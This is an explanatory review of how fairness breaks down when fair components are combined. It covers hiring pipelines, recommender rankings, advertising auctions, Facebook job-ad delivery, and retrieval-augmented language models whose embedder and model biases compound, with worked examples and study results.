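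Dwork and colleagues recommend counting only those hired when the promotion or bonus comes long after hiring, since by then employees compare themselves with other employees. Counting all applicants makes more sense when only the final result matters, such as when interviews immediately follow a résumé screen.

Two people can have the same average chance of promotion even though only one of them knows in advance whether it will happen. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, Charlie and Danielle are equally qualified and equally likely to get an offer. Danielle's offer letter always gives a 70% chance of promotion. Charlie's gives a 100% chance with probability 0.7 and a 0% chance with probability 0.3, so Charlie knows the outcome after reading it.

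To detect this, they define a "mass-moving distance" between two people's possible scores. It is the smallest v for which shifting each score by at most v/2 makes the two distributions agree on all but v/2 of the probability. For Charlie and Danielle the distance is 0.6. Shifts of up to 0.3 can bring Charlie's 100% and Danielle's 70% together, leaving unmatched only the 30% of cases in which Charlie's letter gives 0%. The distance stays small when scores differ only trivially. For example, a score that is always 70% and an even mix of 69% and 71% are at most 0.02 apart.

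### Choosing teams with later rules in mind

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is to design the hiring stage so that it stays fair under a whole family of later scoring rules. They call this property robustness. The company first states which rules it might use. It doesn't have to list them, because it can instead state the largest difference in score that any permitted rule could produce between person u in team C and person v in team C′:

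δ((C, u), (C′, v)) = max |f(C, u) − f(C′, v)| over all permitted rules f

An overestimate of this difference also works, though it restricts hiring more.

For each pair of candidates, the designer of the hiring stage then sorts the teams they might join into clusters. Within a cluster, no permitted rule treats the two people more differently than d allows. For example, suppose every permitted rule gives Sam and Lee the same score when they have the same colleague. Then the team with Priya is in one cluster and the team with Tom is in another.

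Finally, the designer sets the hiring probabilities so that similar people have similar chances of ending up in each cluster. The company could hire Priya and Sam 40% of the time, Priya and Lee 40%, Tom and Sam 10%, and Tom and Lee 10%. All four people have the same chance of a job as before, but Sam and Lee now each have a 22% chance of promotion. Their chances would remain equal if the company later changed the 60/40 split to 65/35.

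Dwork and colleagues proved that a hiring stage built this way is fair under every permitted rule, up to a constant factor. The result can cover all applicants or only those hired, depending on which probabilities the designer compares. It limits differences in certainty as well as in averages. For some families of rules, they also proved that no weaker condition on hiring is enough.

The remedy limits which teams the company can form. In one family of rules, a person who takes someone else's place on a team gets a similar score if the two people are similar. For this family, the company can give each candidate a probability that respects d, toss a weighted coin for each, and draw the team at random from those who win. If too few win, it starts again. This selects people almost independently, so the company can't make sure that a team of engineers also has a designer. It can form more structured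 teams if it promises that later rules will depend only on how many people of each quality level are on the team. Even then, it has to hire similar shares of people from similar levels.

For some families, no fair hiring stage is robust. Suppose a, b and c are equally good, and the possible teams are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. A later rule gives each member of {a, b} a score of 0, each member of {a, c} a score of 1, and each member of {b, c} a score of 0.5. Fair hiring requires all three teams to be equally likely. Once hired, a has an average score of 0.5, b has 0.25 and c has 0.75.

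The company also can't change the rule after seeing the team, for instance by switching to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person who would get the largest one. The theory assumes that d is the same for hiring and promotion, although a good team member and a good manager may need different skills.

### Testing the whole pipeline instead

Testing the whole pipeline as one unit would be simpler, and Dwork and colleagues accept that it would catch unfairness. They object that it gives designers little guidance on how to build each stage, can miss problems like those in the offer letters, and ties the company to one promotion rule. The last objection seems the most serious. A tester can deal with the offer-letter problem by measuring outcomes and their certainty among those hired. But employers often change their pay policies, and a manager who sets bonuses may not know that software selected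 the team. Robust hiring allows such changes without a new test as long as managers stay within the permitted family of rules, though someone would have to check that they do.

Experiments with language models also suggest that unequal treatment can occur without showing up in final outcomes. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put altered versions of real CVs through two committees of language-model agents, one that screened candidates and one that decided whom to hire. Career gaps often led agents to express suspicion in their private assessments but didn't cause large differences in hiring. This is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than a difference in who gets hired, because keyword rules identified much of the suspicion and nobody carried out the investigations that agents asked for. The committees judged each candidate separately, so the experiment doesn't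 test the effect of teammates.

### Later work on selection and comparison

Later theory has improved the selection stage. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2020) looks for the selection with the highest expected total score in which any two candidates' chances of being picked differ by no more than their scores. If a company picks two of four people with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the solution is to pick them with probabilities of 0.125, 0.325, 0.625 and 0.925. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) uses the same solution for lotteries based on reviewers' scores.

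This solution sets each person's chance of selection but doesn't control who gets selected together. Both ways of forming teams from Priya, Tom, Sam and Lee give everyone the same chance of a job, but Sam and Lee are treated equally at promotion under only one of them. An employer who adopted the solution would still need to plan for the promotion stage.

Language models can also make the kind of comparison that causes the problem. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that adding a decoy, a candidate whose presence makes another look better, could change which candidate a model chose. The effect was strongest when the decoy and the candidate it favored had the same gender. The test used two or three candidates with only two qualifications each, so the effect could differ with full résumés.

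The comparison can even be accidental, because companies often save money by asking a model to judge many items in one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave batches of 25 items to five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a separate verdict on each item. Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions about whether a comment was harmful or a student's answer was correct. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. For four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6–15% of decisions. On the easier task of rating reviews, new batches changed only 2.9–3.9% of the smaller models' decisions.

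A standard accuracy check would probably miss this, because the models' ability to separate harmful from harmless comments, or right from wrong answers, changed little. Most of the effect came from the order of the items and each item's position. The mix of other items in the batch accounted for 11–22% of the variation between batches.

Xie and Alanwar didn't test hiring, but the same thing could happen if an employer scored résumés in batches. With random batches, all applicants would face roughly the same distribution of competitors, so the errors would be arbitrary and wouldn't consistently harm one group. But if the employer made a separate batch for each university or recruitment agency, similar applicants could face consistently stronger or weaker competition. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. In a cohort pipeline, that would keep other candidates from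 influencing each score, so a fair selection stage would work with a fair scoring rule without any special design.

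## Recommendations and advertisements ranked by several fair models

A recommender system that combines the scores of several models can produce an unfair ranking even if it scores each item independently of the others. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a site that recommends books. One model predicts the chance that a user will click on a book, and a second predicts the rating that a user who clicks will give it. The site ranks books by the product of the two predictions.

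| | Book 1 (non-white author) | Book 2 (non-white author) | Book 3 (white author) | Book 4 (white author) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The click model alone would rank the books in the order 2, 4, 3, 1, and the rating model alone would rank them 1, 3, 4, 2. Either way, each group has one book in the top half, but ranking by the product of the two scores puts both white authors' books first.

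Every book's two scores add up to 0.5, so their product is larger the closer they are to each other. The non-white authors' books have one low score and one high score, such as a low chance of a click and a high rating, so their products are small. Both groups average 0.25 on each model, but the covariance between the two scores is −0.0225 for non-white authors and −0.0025 for white authors. Testing each model separately misses this difference, just as it does with two hiring screens.

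The site can't easily solve the problem by dropping a model, because ranking by clicks alone would promote clickbait, and ranking by ratings alone would promote books that few people want to open.

### Two measures of a fair ranking

Wang and colleagues use two measures of fairness. Ranking exposure gives each position a value that falls with its rank, then adds up the values for each group:

Exposure(A) = Σ rank(x)^(−w), summed over the items x in group A

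Gap = |Exposure(A) − Exposure(B)| / (Exposure(A) + Exposure(B))

A larger w concentrates the value at the top. This measure resembles demographic parity because it ignores whether users want the items.

The result for the four books depends on how much each position is worth. If the top two positions are worth 1 and the others 0, each model has a gap of 0 and the product has a gap of 1, the largest possible. With w = 0.65, which Wang and colleagues use in their experiments, the four positions are worth about 1, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.41. Each model alone favours non-white authors by 0.11, because one of their books comes first, while the product favours white authors by 0.29.

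Pairwise ranking accuracy is closer to equal opportunity. It uses pairs of items, one from each group, in which users clicked on only one item. The accuracy for group A is the chance that the system ranks the clicked item higher when that item belongs to A:

Pr(score of x > score of y | x in A, y in B, users clicked x and not y)

The gap is the difference between this figure and the same figure for group B.

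Two models can also each have equal pairwise accuracy across groups but unequal accuracy when combined. Suppose they give group A's clicked items scores of (1, 4) and (4, 1), group B's clicked items (1, 1) and (4, 4), and the unclicked items in both groups (2, 3) and (3, 2). Each model alone ranks the clicked item higher in half of each group's pairs. If the combined system ranks items by the product of their scores, A's clicked items get 4 and 4, B's get 1 and 16, and every unclicked item gets 6. The system then ranks the clicked item higher in none of group A's pairs and half of group B's.

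### When fair models combine fairly

Wang and colleagues proved that fair models combine fairly under a symmetry condition. A model is fair in this sense if the median logarithm of its scores is the same in both groups. Multiplying two models' scores adds their logarithms, L₀ and L₁. The condition is that L₀, L₁ and their sum have symmetric distributions in each group.

The proof relies on the fact that the mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal. Means always add, although medians in general don't, so

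median(L₀ + L₁) = mean(L₀ + L₁) = mean(L₀) + mean(L₁) = median(L₀) + median(L₁)

Both terms on the right are the same for the two groups, so the combined score has the same median in each group. Half of each group's items are therefore in the top half of the ranking.

The example of the four books doesn't contradict this theorem, because the models rank the two groups evenly but aren't fair in the sense the theorem requires. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 0.1 and 0.4 is 0.2, while the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.3 is about 0.245.

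If two models always agree on which item in a pair should rank higher, multiplying their scores keeps that order. The combined system then has the same pairwise accuracy as each model, so it is fair by that measure if they are.

### Replacing one model's scores

Before retraining any of its models, a company can use Wang and colleagues' method, counterfactual testing, to check whether repairing them separately would make the whole ranking fair. The tester sorts each group's items by one model's score and gives the top item in group B the score of the top item in group A, the second item the score of the second, and so on. The model's scores then have the same distribution in both groups. The tester multiplies these new scores by the other models' original scores, ranks the items again and measures how much the gap between the groups has narrowed. A variant for pairwise accuracy matches the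 score differences between clicked and unclicked items.

In the book example, applying the test to the click model changes the non-white authors' scores from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.3. The products of their click and rating scores become 0.08 and 0.03, so each group again has one book in the top half. If the tester also repairs the rating model, all four books tie at 0.06.

This won't always work, because two groups can have the same set of scores on each model but different combinations of scores across models. If one group's items score (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the other's score (1, 2) and (2, 1), the products are 1 and 4 in the first group but 2 and 2 in the second. Repairing only one model can even make the ranking less fair, for instance when two models' opposite biases were cancelling out.

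Wang and colleagues ran the test on simulated scores, a public dataset of German credit applicants and a large commercial recommender system. The first three rows below give the gap in exposure, and the last gives the gap in pairwise accuracy.

| | No repair | Best single repair | All models repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, independent scores | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.037 |
| Simulated, opposed scores in one group | 0.540 | 0.464 | 0.252 |
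| German credit data | 0.216 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| Commercial recommender | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.022 |

No single repair was enough in any row, but repairing every model removed most of the gap in three of the four. The exception was the simulation in which one group's items tended to score high on one model and low on the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a loss of symmetry. A likelier cause is that this group's combined scores bunch in the middle, so few of its items reach the top positions, where exposure is highest. The symmetry theorem doesn't cover this effect because it concerns only the top and bottom halves of the ranking.

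The German credit result is weaker evidence about real systems because Wang and colleagues built the score themselves, by multiplying four attributes of each person, such as age and the amount of credit. They then compared the exposure of men and women.

The commercial system multiplies a predicted chance of a click by two predictions of user satisfaction. Before any repair, it ranked the clicked item higher in 58.6% of pairs when that item belonged to group A, and in 74.1% when it belonged to group B. Matching the differences in score raised group A's accuracy to 76.3% and left group B's unchanged. A simpler method, which matched the scores themselves, closed the gap almost as well but lowered group B's accuracy to 65.5%. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show whether a repair helped one group or harmed the other.

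Wang and colleagues then retrained the commercial models, adding a penalty for differences between the groups. Retraining only the click model left a gap of 0.080, and retraining only one of the two satisfaction models left a gap of 0.088 or 0.067, depending on which one. Retraining all three independently left a gap of 0.013. This helps companies in which separate teams build the models, because the teams don't have to coordinate their training.

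The counterfactual test correctly predicted that repairing all the models would largely work, but it was less reliable for choosing which model to repair first. In the test, the first satisfaction model was the best single repair and the second was the worst, but retraining reversed their order. The data had changed somewhat in between, which may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that fairness combined well in this system because most of its models' scores were correlated. A system whose models often disagree might do worse.

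### Two advertisers and one slot

The models in a recommender work towards one ranking, but advertisers with unrelated aims also compete for the same space. Suppose an employer and a grocery service both want the single advertising slot on a page that Ana and Ben are about to open. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids on each with probability 0.5. Ana is likelier to buy groceries online, so the grocery service bids on Ana with probability 0.8 and on Ben with probability 0.2. If both advertisers bid, the grocery service wins. The chances of seeing the job advertisement are

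Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1

Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4

Ben is four times as likely as Ana to see the ad, although an audit of the employer's bids would find that it treats them identically.

This breaks what Dwork and Ilvento call multiple-task fairness, which is individual fairness applied to each task separately. They proved that the problem can arise with almost any two tasks. The only condition is that each task's similarity measure places some pair of people strictly between identical and completely different. Then, for any rule for choosing a winner when both advertisers bid, there are two bidding strategies that are each individually fair but together violate multiple-task fairness.

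The theorem proves only that such strategies exist, but ordinary strategies can cause the violation too. If the grocery service wins ties and bids on two equally qualified people at different rates, any employer that bids on both at the same rate will reach one more often than the other. Settling ties with a coin toss reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. Ana's chance of seeing the job advertisement would still be 0.30 and Ben's 0.45.

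To see how common such violations might be, Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students whom a university could invite to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch held at the same time. Each event chose guests in an individually fair way. When students chosen for both events were always invited to the pizza lunch, about 20% of pairs of students had seminar chances that differed by more than fairness allowed. The excess averaged 0.07 among those pairs and was typically about 0.39 in the worst pair. When a coin toss decided which invitation these students received, the excesses were smaller but affected both events.

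### Choosing the task first

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, removes the competition between advertisers. The platform first picks an advertiser at random, with the same probabilities for every user. It then runs only that advertiser's classifier, which decides whether to show the advertisement. If the platform picks each advertiser half the time, Ana and Ben both see the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ana sees the grocery advertisement with probability 0.4, and Ben with probability 0.1.

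The method works because it multiplies everyone's chance for a task by the same number, which can't increase the difference between two people's chances. It also preserves group conditions such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. The advertisers don't have to cooperate or change their classifiers, since the platform can carry out the whole method itself.

RandomizeThenClassify leaves more space unused. With the original auction, the slot would be empty 10% of the time for Ana and 40% of the time for Ben. With RandomizeThenClassify, these figures rise to 35% and 65%. In the student simulation, the method lost about half the value of the invitations. Raising each student's chances by 10% to compensate reduced the loss to about 40%.

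The employer could instead adjust its own bids. If it bid on Ana with probability 0.5 and on Ben with probability 0.125, each would see the job advertisement 10% of the time. To choose these probabilities, the employer would need to know how often the grocery service bids on each person. Its bids would also fail an isolated fairness test, because they would treat two equally qualified people very differently. An auditor who required every advertiser to bid fairly would therefore rule out this way of making the system fair.

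A cruder adjustment can hide the problem. Suppose half of the women on a site are mothers, and the grocery service bids on mothers with probability 0.8 and on nobody else. An employer that bids on everyone with probability 0.5 reaches 50% of men, 50% of the other women and 10% of mothers, or 30% of women overall. If it notices the gap and raises its bids on women to about 0.83, it reaches 50% of women and achieves demographic parity. But it now reaches 83% of the other women and only 17% of mothers. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the employer may be unable to detect this disparity, because employment data rarely include parental status and the law may forbid collecting it.

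According to *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020), no mechanism can guarantee both multiple-task fairness and good overall results for users when some users attract more competition than others. Enforcing multiple-task fairness sometimes leaves every user worse off. The paper instead proposes letting users choose a few categories of advertisement they care about, and requiring fairness among the advertisements within each category. Ana could then choose jobs over groceries, although this relies on users knowing which opportunities they would otherwise miss.

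### Who sees job advertisements

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a pattern on Facebook that fits this account. They ran an advertisement in 191 countries for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Each campaign targeted both men and women, but over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement. The gap was widest in mid-career. Between the ages of 35 and 44, Facebook showed the advertisement about 412,000 times to men and 284,000 times to women.

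They ruled out several other explanations. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% compared with 0.131%), so Facebook's software hadn't learned that women weren't interested. Women didn't spend less time on the site than men. The gap was also unrelated to countries' levels of female education, female employment or general gender inequality.

Prices offered a better explanation. In an earlier presentation of the study, Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) reported that the platform's suggested bids were about five cents higher for women on average. Data from an online retailer suggested why other advertisers might pay more to reach women. Among people under 35 who clicked on its advertisements, women were more likely than men to put a product in their basket. The careers campaign capped its bids at 20 cents per click in most countries and paid about nine cents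 per click for both men and women, as would be expected if it lost the more expensive auctions for women.

Small campaigns on Google, Instagram and Twitter also reached more men. On Google, men received 38,000 views and women about 27,000. The gap on Instagram was proportionally much larger, at about 9,600 views to 1,600, but men also clicked more often there, so competition may not be the main cause.

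This evidence for competition is indirect, because Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't see rival bids or vary them at random. Other studies suggest that price isn't the whole explanation. *STEM and teens* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with high-school students in which girls received 24 fewer views than boys on average, even though the two groups cost the same to reach.

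Competition also can't easily explain why different job advertisements with the same targeting reach different people. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v Meta is the most important tech case* describes a study in which Facebook showed lumber-industry jobs to an audience that was 90% male and supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female. In another study, the same advertisements produced a statistically significant gender bias on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. The outcome of Facebook's auction depends on both the advertiser's bid and Facebook's estimate of how relevant the advertisement is to each user. Skewed estimates could therefore produce such differences even if every advertiser bid the same amount for men and women.

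An advertiser could try to fix the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women and paying more for the one aimed at women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, the platform automatically rejected the advertisement, because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at only one gender. They also doubt that publishing the software's code would help regulators. The code would probably show only that the software minimises advertisers' costs, and the unequal result depends on what other advertisers bid.

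Regulators have begun to examine who receives advertisements. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights ruled that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements treats users differently by gender, which amounts to indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

In the United States, Meta agreed in a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice to change how it delivers housing advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the resulting software, the Variance Reduction System, on real advertisements. The system reduced disparities between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allows this because Meta can meet its targets by showing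 an advertisement less to the group that had been seeing it more. The targets are also based on views instead of the number of people reached, so showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women can count as progress. At least some of the lost reach was avoidable, since the evaluators' own method reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers.

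## A retriever that chooses what a language model reads

In the ranking systems above, a fixed rule combines the models' scores, so anyone who knows the scores can calculate the result. When one component chooses a text for a language model to read, no such rule exists, so researchers have to find out by experiment how the two biases combine.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a component called an embedder turns each document in a collection, the corpus, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts each question the same way, and the software finds the document whose numbers are closest to the question's. The language model then receives the question and the document and writes an answer. If someone asks for a famous singer and the embedder is biased towards men, it might retrieve a page about Michael Jackson. The model would then probably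 name him, even if it would have named Whitney Houston without the page.

### One scale for every part

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, scored the embedder, the language model and the whole system on the same scale:

b = (1/|S|) × Σ (b₁(s) − b₂(s)), summed over the texts s in the set S

For gender, b₁(s) is 1 if a text concerns a woman and b₂(s) is 1 if it concerns a man. For politics, b₁ marks conservative texts and b₂ liberal ones. A score of −1 means every text concerns men, for gender, or takes a liberal view, for politics, and 0 means an even balance. The texts are retrieved documents when the score describes the embedder, and answers when it describes the model or the system. The score measures which way the texts lean and doesn't compare how the system treats different users.

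The test had 145 questions about public figures, whose correct answers included both men and women, and 200 political questions, each with one liberal and one conservative answer. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the documents. On political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so the embedder's political scores are rough.

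Kim and colleagues started with GTE-base, a small embedder of 109 million parameters that favoured men and liberal views. They trained 60 new versions of it to retrieve more documents about women and 60 to retrieve more conservative documents. They then chose 20 from each group, spread evenly across the range of bias, and combined each of these 40 with six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. In each of the resulting 240 systems, the language model received only the document closest to the query.

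For every language model, the system's bias rose roughly in a straight line as the embedder's bias rose. Kim and colleagues describe the line as

R = s × E + L + ε

where R is the system's bias, E the embedder's, L the language model's when it answers without a document, and ε a remainder for other influences, such as how relevant the document is. The sensitivity, s, is the slope of the system's response curve. If s is 0.6, moving the embedder's bias from −0.4 to −0.1 moves the system's bias by 0.18.

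One question was about the role government should play in the move to renewable energy. When the original embedder retrieved a passage favouring government support, Llama 8B chose the liberal answer. When a retrained embedder retrieved a Republican passage about free markets, Llama 8B switched to the conservative answer, but Gemma 9B still chose the liberal one. Over many questions, a model that switches more often has a steeper slope.

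### Checking the formula

The paper's figures for Llama 8B with the original embedder show why a buyer can't test the embedder and the language model separately and then add up the results, even though the formula seems to allow it.

| | Model alone (L) | Embedder (E) | System (R) | Slope if the remainder is zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | −0.52 | −0.25 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Politics | −0.85 | −0.43 | −0.50 | −0.81 |

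The gender results are consistent with a positive slope. The system scored −0.62, lower than either part alone but above their sum of −0.77. Some other pipelines go beyond the sum of their parts. With only 145 questions, each gender score has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the change from −0.52 to −0.62 could be chance.

On politics, the embedder and the language model both lean liberal, but the full system leans less than the model alone. Without a remainder, the slope would have to be negative, meaning that a more liberal embedder would produce more conservative answers. The experiment found the opposite, so the remainder must be large. Seven of the twelve combinations of model and topic would need a negative slope if there were no remainder.

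The paper also gives the embedder bias at which each system became neutral, which makes it possible to estimate the real slope. For Llama 8B on politics, that bias was 0.40. If the original embedder lies on the same line, the line passes through (−0.43, −0.50) and (0.40, 0), so

s = 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.43) ≈ 0.60

With a neutral embedder, the system would then score about −0.24. The model alone scored −0.85, so the remainder is about 0.61, which is larger than the system's entire bias. On gender, the same method gives a slope of about 0.98 and a remainder of about 0.15. The slope of 0.40 in the table was therefore far too low, though its sign was plausible.

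The next table applies this method to politics for all six models. The last two columns are estimates.

| | Model alone | System with original embedder | Embedder bias that makes the system neutral | Slope | System with neutral embedder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
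| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 |

Llama 405B and Mistral have the same bias alone, but very different slopes and intercepts. A simple account explains most of this. Suppose a model follows the document in a share s of cases and otherwise answers as it would alone. Then

R = s × E + (1 − s) × L

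The model's own bias matters less when the slope is steeper. This predicts the last column to within 0.1 for every model. The instructions probably contributed too. In the political prompt, which is in their appendix, Kim and colleagues told the model to answer based on the document when there was one, so its task was slightly different when it was tested alone.

The account doesn't explain the results for gender, where slopes are near 1 but the systems would still score between −0.30 and −0.40 with a neutral embedder. One possible reason is that a document scores 0 if it mentions both a man and a woman, or neither. An embedder can therefore count as neutral while retrieving many documents that don't determine the answer, and the model then names a man, as it usually would.

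The system's bias is therefore linear in the embedder's bias, but the slope and intercept can only be measured on the assembled system, not worked out from separate tests.

### An embedder biased the other way

In 11 of the 12 combinations, the embedder that made the system neutral favoured women or conservative views. The exception was Gemma 27B on politics, where the model's answers barely depended on the document. With a neutral embedder, Llama 8B's answers about public figures would still score about −0.37, a bias towards men. The system's score rises by 0.98 for each unit of embedder bias towards women, so an embedder bias of about 0.38 would cancel this.

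In an isolated test, the corrected embedder would look worse than the original because it is further from neutral (0.38 compared with −0.25), yet it shrinks the system's bias from −0.62 to about zero. A company that insisted on a neutral embedder would end up with a more biased system than one that used the corrected embedder.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) concludes that organisations can cheaply reduce bias in law-enforcement search by choosing their embedding model carefully. That makes sense when officers read the search results themselves, but if a language model reads them first, the least biased embedding model may not produce the least biased answers.

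The correction did little harm to search quality. On a standard measure of the top result's relevance, the original embedder scored 0.526, the gender-corrected ones scored 0.519 to 0.528, and the politically corrected ones scored 0.481 to 0.526. But the correction only works if the slope is steep enough. Qwen 2 7B had a strong liberal bias and such a shallow political slope that changing the embedder couldn't make the system neutral.

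Two simpler remedies also have limits. Kim and colleagues tried choosing at random among the top three or eight documents, which changed almost nothing because most of those documents leaned the same way. A developer could also have software rewrite the question before the search. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the limits of changing only the query by distinguishing biases in how a query and a document interact from biases in how the embedder encodes documents.

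### When the model or the documents change

Such a correction may suit only one language model and one corpus. Changing the model is a serious problem for politics but a minor one for gender. The ideal gender bias for the embedder was between 0.32 and 0.38 for all six models, so one embedder could serve them all. On politics, the ideal bias ranged from −0.22 to 0.53. If a company corrected its embedder for Mistral and then switched to Llama 405B, the estimates above predict a bias of 1.00 × 0.53 − 0.04 = 0.49. The system would then lean about as conservative as the uncorrected one leaned liberal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot choose the right embedder without first trying it on a similar model and similar questions.

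To test the effect of changing the corpus, the researchers built two small balanced collections, with 352 documents for gender and 2,564 for politics, and varied the share of documents on each side. Llama 405B answered the questions. An embedder that made the system neutral on the balanced collection kept it close to neutral after small shifts in the mix. Larger shifts changed the system's bias in proportion, so the embedder no longer kept it neutral. With an embedder trained far past the neutral point, the relation between the mix and the system's bias was no longer linear.

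These experiments address only part of the objection, because the researchers chose the corrected embedder on the small collection itself. They didn't check whether an embedder corrected for one corpus would stay neutral on an unrelated one. When they repeated the main experiment with different corpora, and then with a second embedder, they again found straight lines, though the second embedder gave somewhat different slopes. The linear form therefore seems to carry over better than the exact slopes.

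### More direct tests

Retraining an embedder can change how relevant its documents are as well as which side they favour. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues avoided this problem in *ReFaRAG* by leaving the embedder unchanged. They split a corpus of political statements into liberal and conservative halves, retrieved the best match from each, and chose which one the model would read by a weighted random draw. The system's bias again followed a straight line for each of four models, and the separate scores again did not predict the system's score. Llama 8B scored −0.74 alone, the embedder scored −0.17 and the system scored −0.33, which would require a slope of −2.4 if there were no remainder.

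Reordering documents also suits a company that buys an embedder it can't retrain, although the company still needs to know which side each document favours.

Real systems usually give the model several documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each position in the list its own slope:

R = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + wₖ × Eₖ + intercept

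They fitted this to systems with two, three or five documents, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On politics, the formula explained about 90% or more of the variation among document mixes left out of the fitting. On gender, it explained about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma with five. The slopes differed between models. For example, Llama's answers depended most on the first documents, while Qwen's gender answers depended more on the later ones.

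They then used the formula to select relevant documents that should keep the system's bias within 0.1 of zero. The predicted bias was within this limit in all 24 combinations of model, topic and number of documents, and the measured bias was within it in 17. The largest miss was for Gemma on the gender topic with five documents, where the bias still shrank from −0.42 to −0.25.

In the same experiments, two language models looked fair alone but not when given a retrieved document. Each gender question offered a man and a woman who both fit the description. Llama 8B alone scored −0.07, which would pass most audits. With one document from a retriever that scored −0.80, the system also scored −0.80. Mistral 7B alone refused to answer any of the gender questions. A refusal favours neither side, so it scored exactly 0, but that score doesn't show how Mistral chooses when it does answer. With one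 document, it answered 99% of the questions and scored −0.78.

*Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) looked for unequal treatment by adding irrelevant demographic cues to the input of systems with small language models. The cues caused fairness violations in 28.5% of retrieval tests and in up to 33% of tests of the whole system. Cues about race had the largest effect, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age. The similar rates suggest that retrieval is the main source of the violations, but they don't show whether the same cases failed at both stages.

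### Retrieving and summarising résumés

An employer can use an embedder to find the résumés closest to a job posting and a language model to summarise them for a recruiter. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these two steps separately. They used résumés that were identical except for the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman.

At the retrieval step, four commercial embedding models ranked résumés for 154 job postings. When the researchers changed the name on a top-five résumé to one suggesting another gender or race, the résumé fell out of the top five 46% of the time on average. Changing to another name from the same group had a similar effect, so much of this was general instability. With one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of the top-five résumés out of the top five.

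Some of the effect favoured particular groups, though not the same ones in every model. With mistral-embed, 63% of top-five résumés with men's names fell out of the top five when given women's names, compared with 28% for the reverse change. White men were the largest group in mistral-embed's top 10% of résumés 73% of the time, while Cohere's model most often favoured white women.

Six language models summarised the résumés, and the researchers compared the summaries on five measures, including reading ease and how positive the language was. Changing the race that a name suggested produced a statistically significant difference in up to 20% of tests, and changing the gender did so in at most 3%.

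Seshadri and colleagues suggest that the two biases could compound. In their worst case, changing racial cues filters out about 70% of candidates, and 20% of those who remain then get less favourable summaries. The results don't support the second figure, because the 20% is a share of statistical tests, not of candidates, and a significant difference can favour either group. The study also didn't restrict the summaries to résumés that the embedder had retrieved, and no recruiter or model used the summaries to make a hiring decision. It therefore can't show whether the groups that lose at retrieval also lose in the summaries, or whether one step offsets the other.

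In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that judged the applicant's fit for the job. The factual sentences stayed largely stable, but the judgement sometimes changed with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another language model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, these changes made its decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. An audit of group averages could miss this violation of individual fairness.

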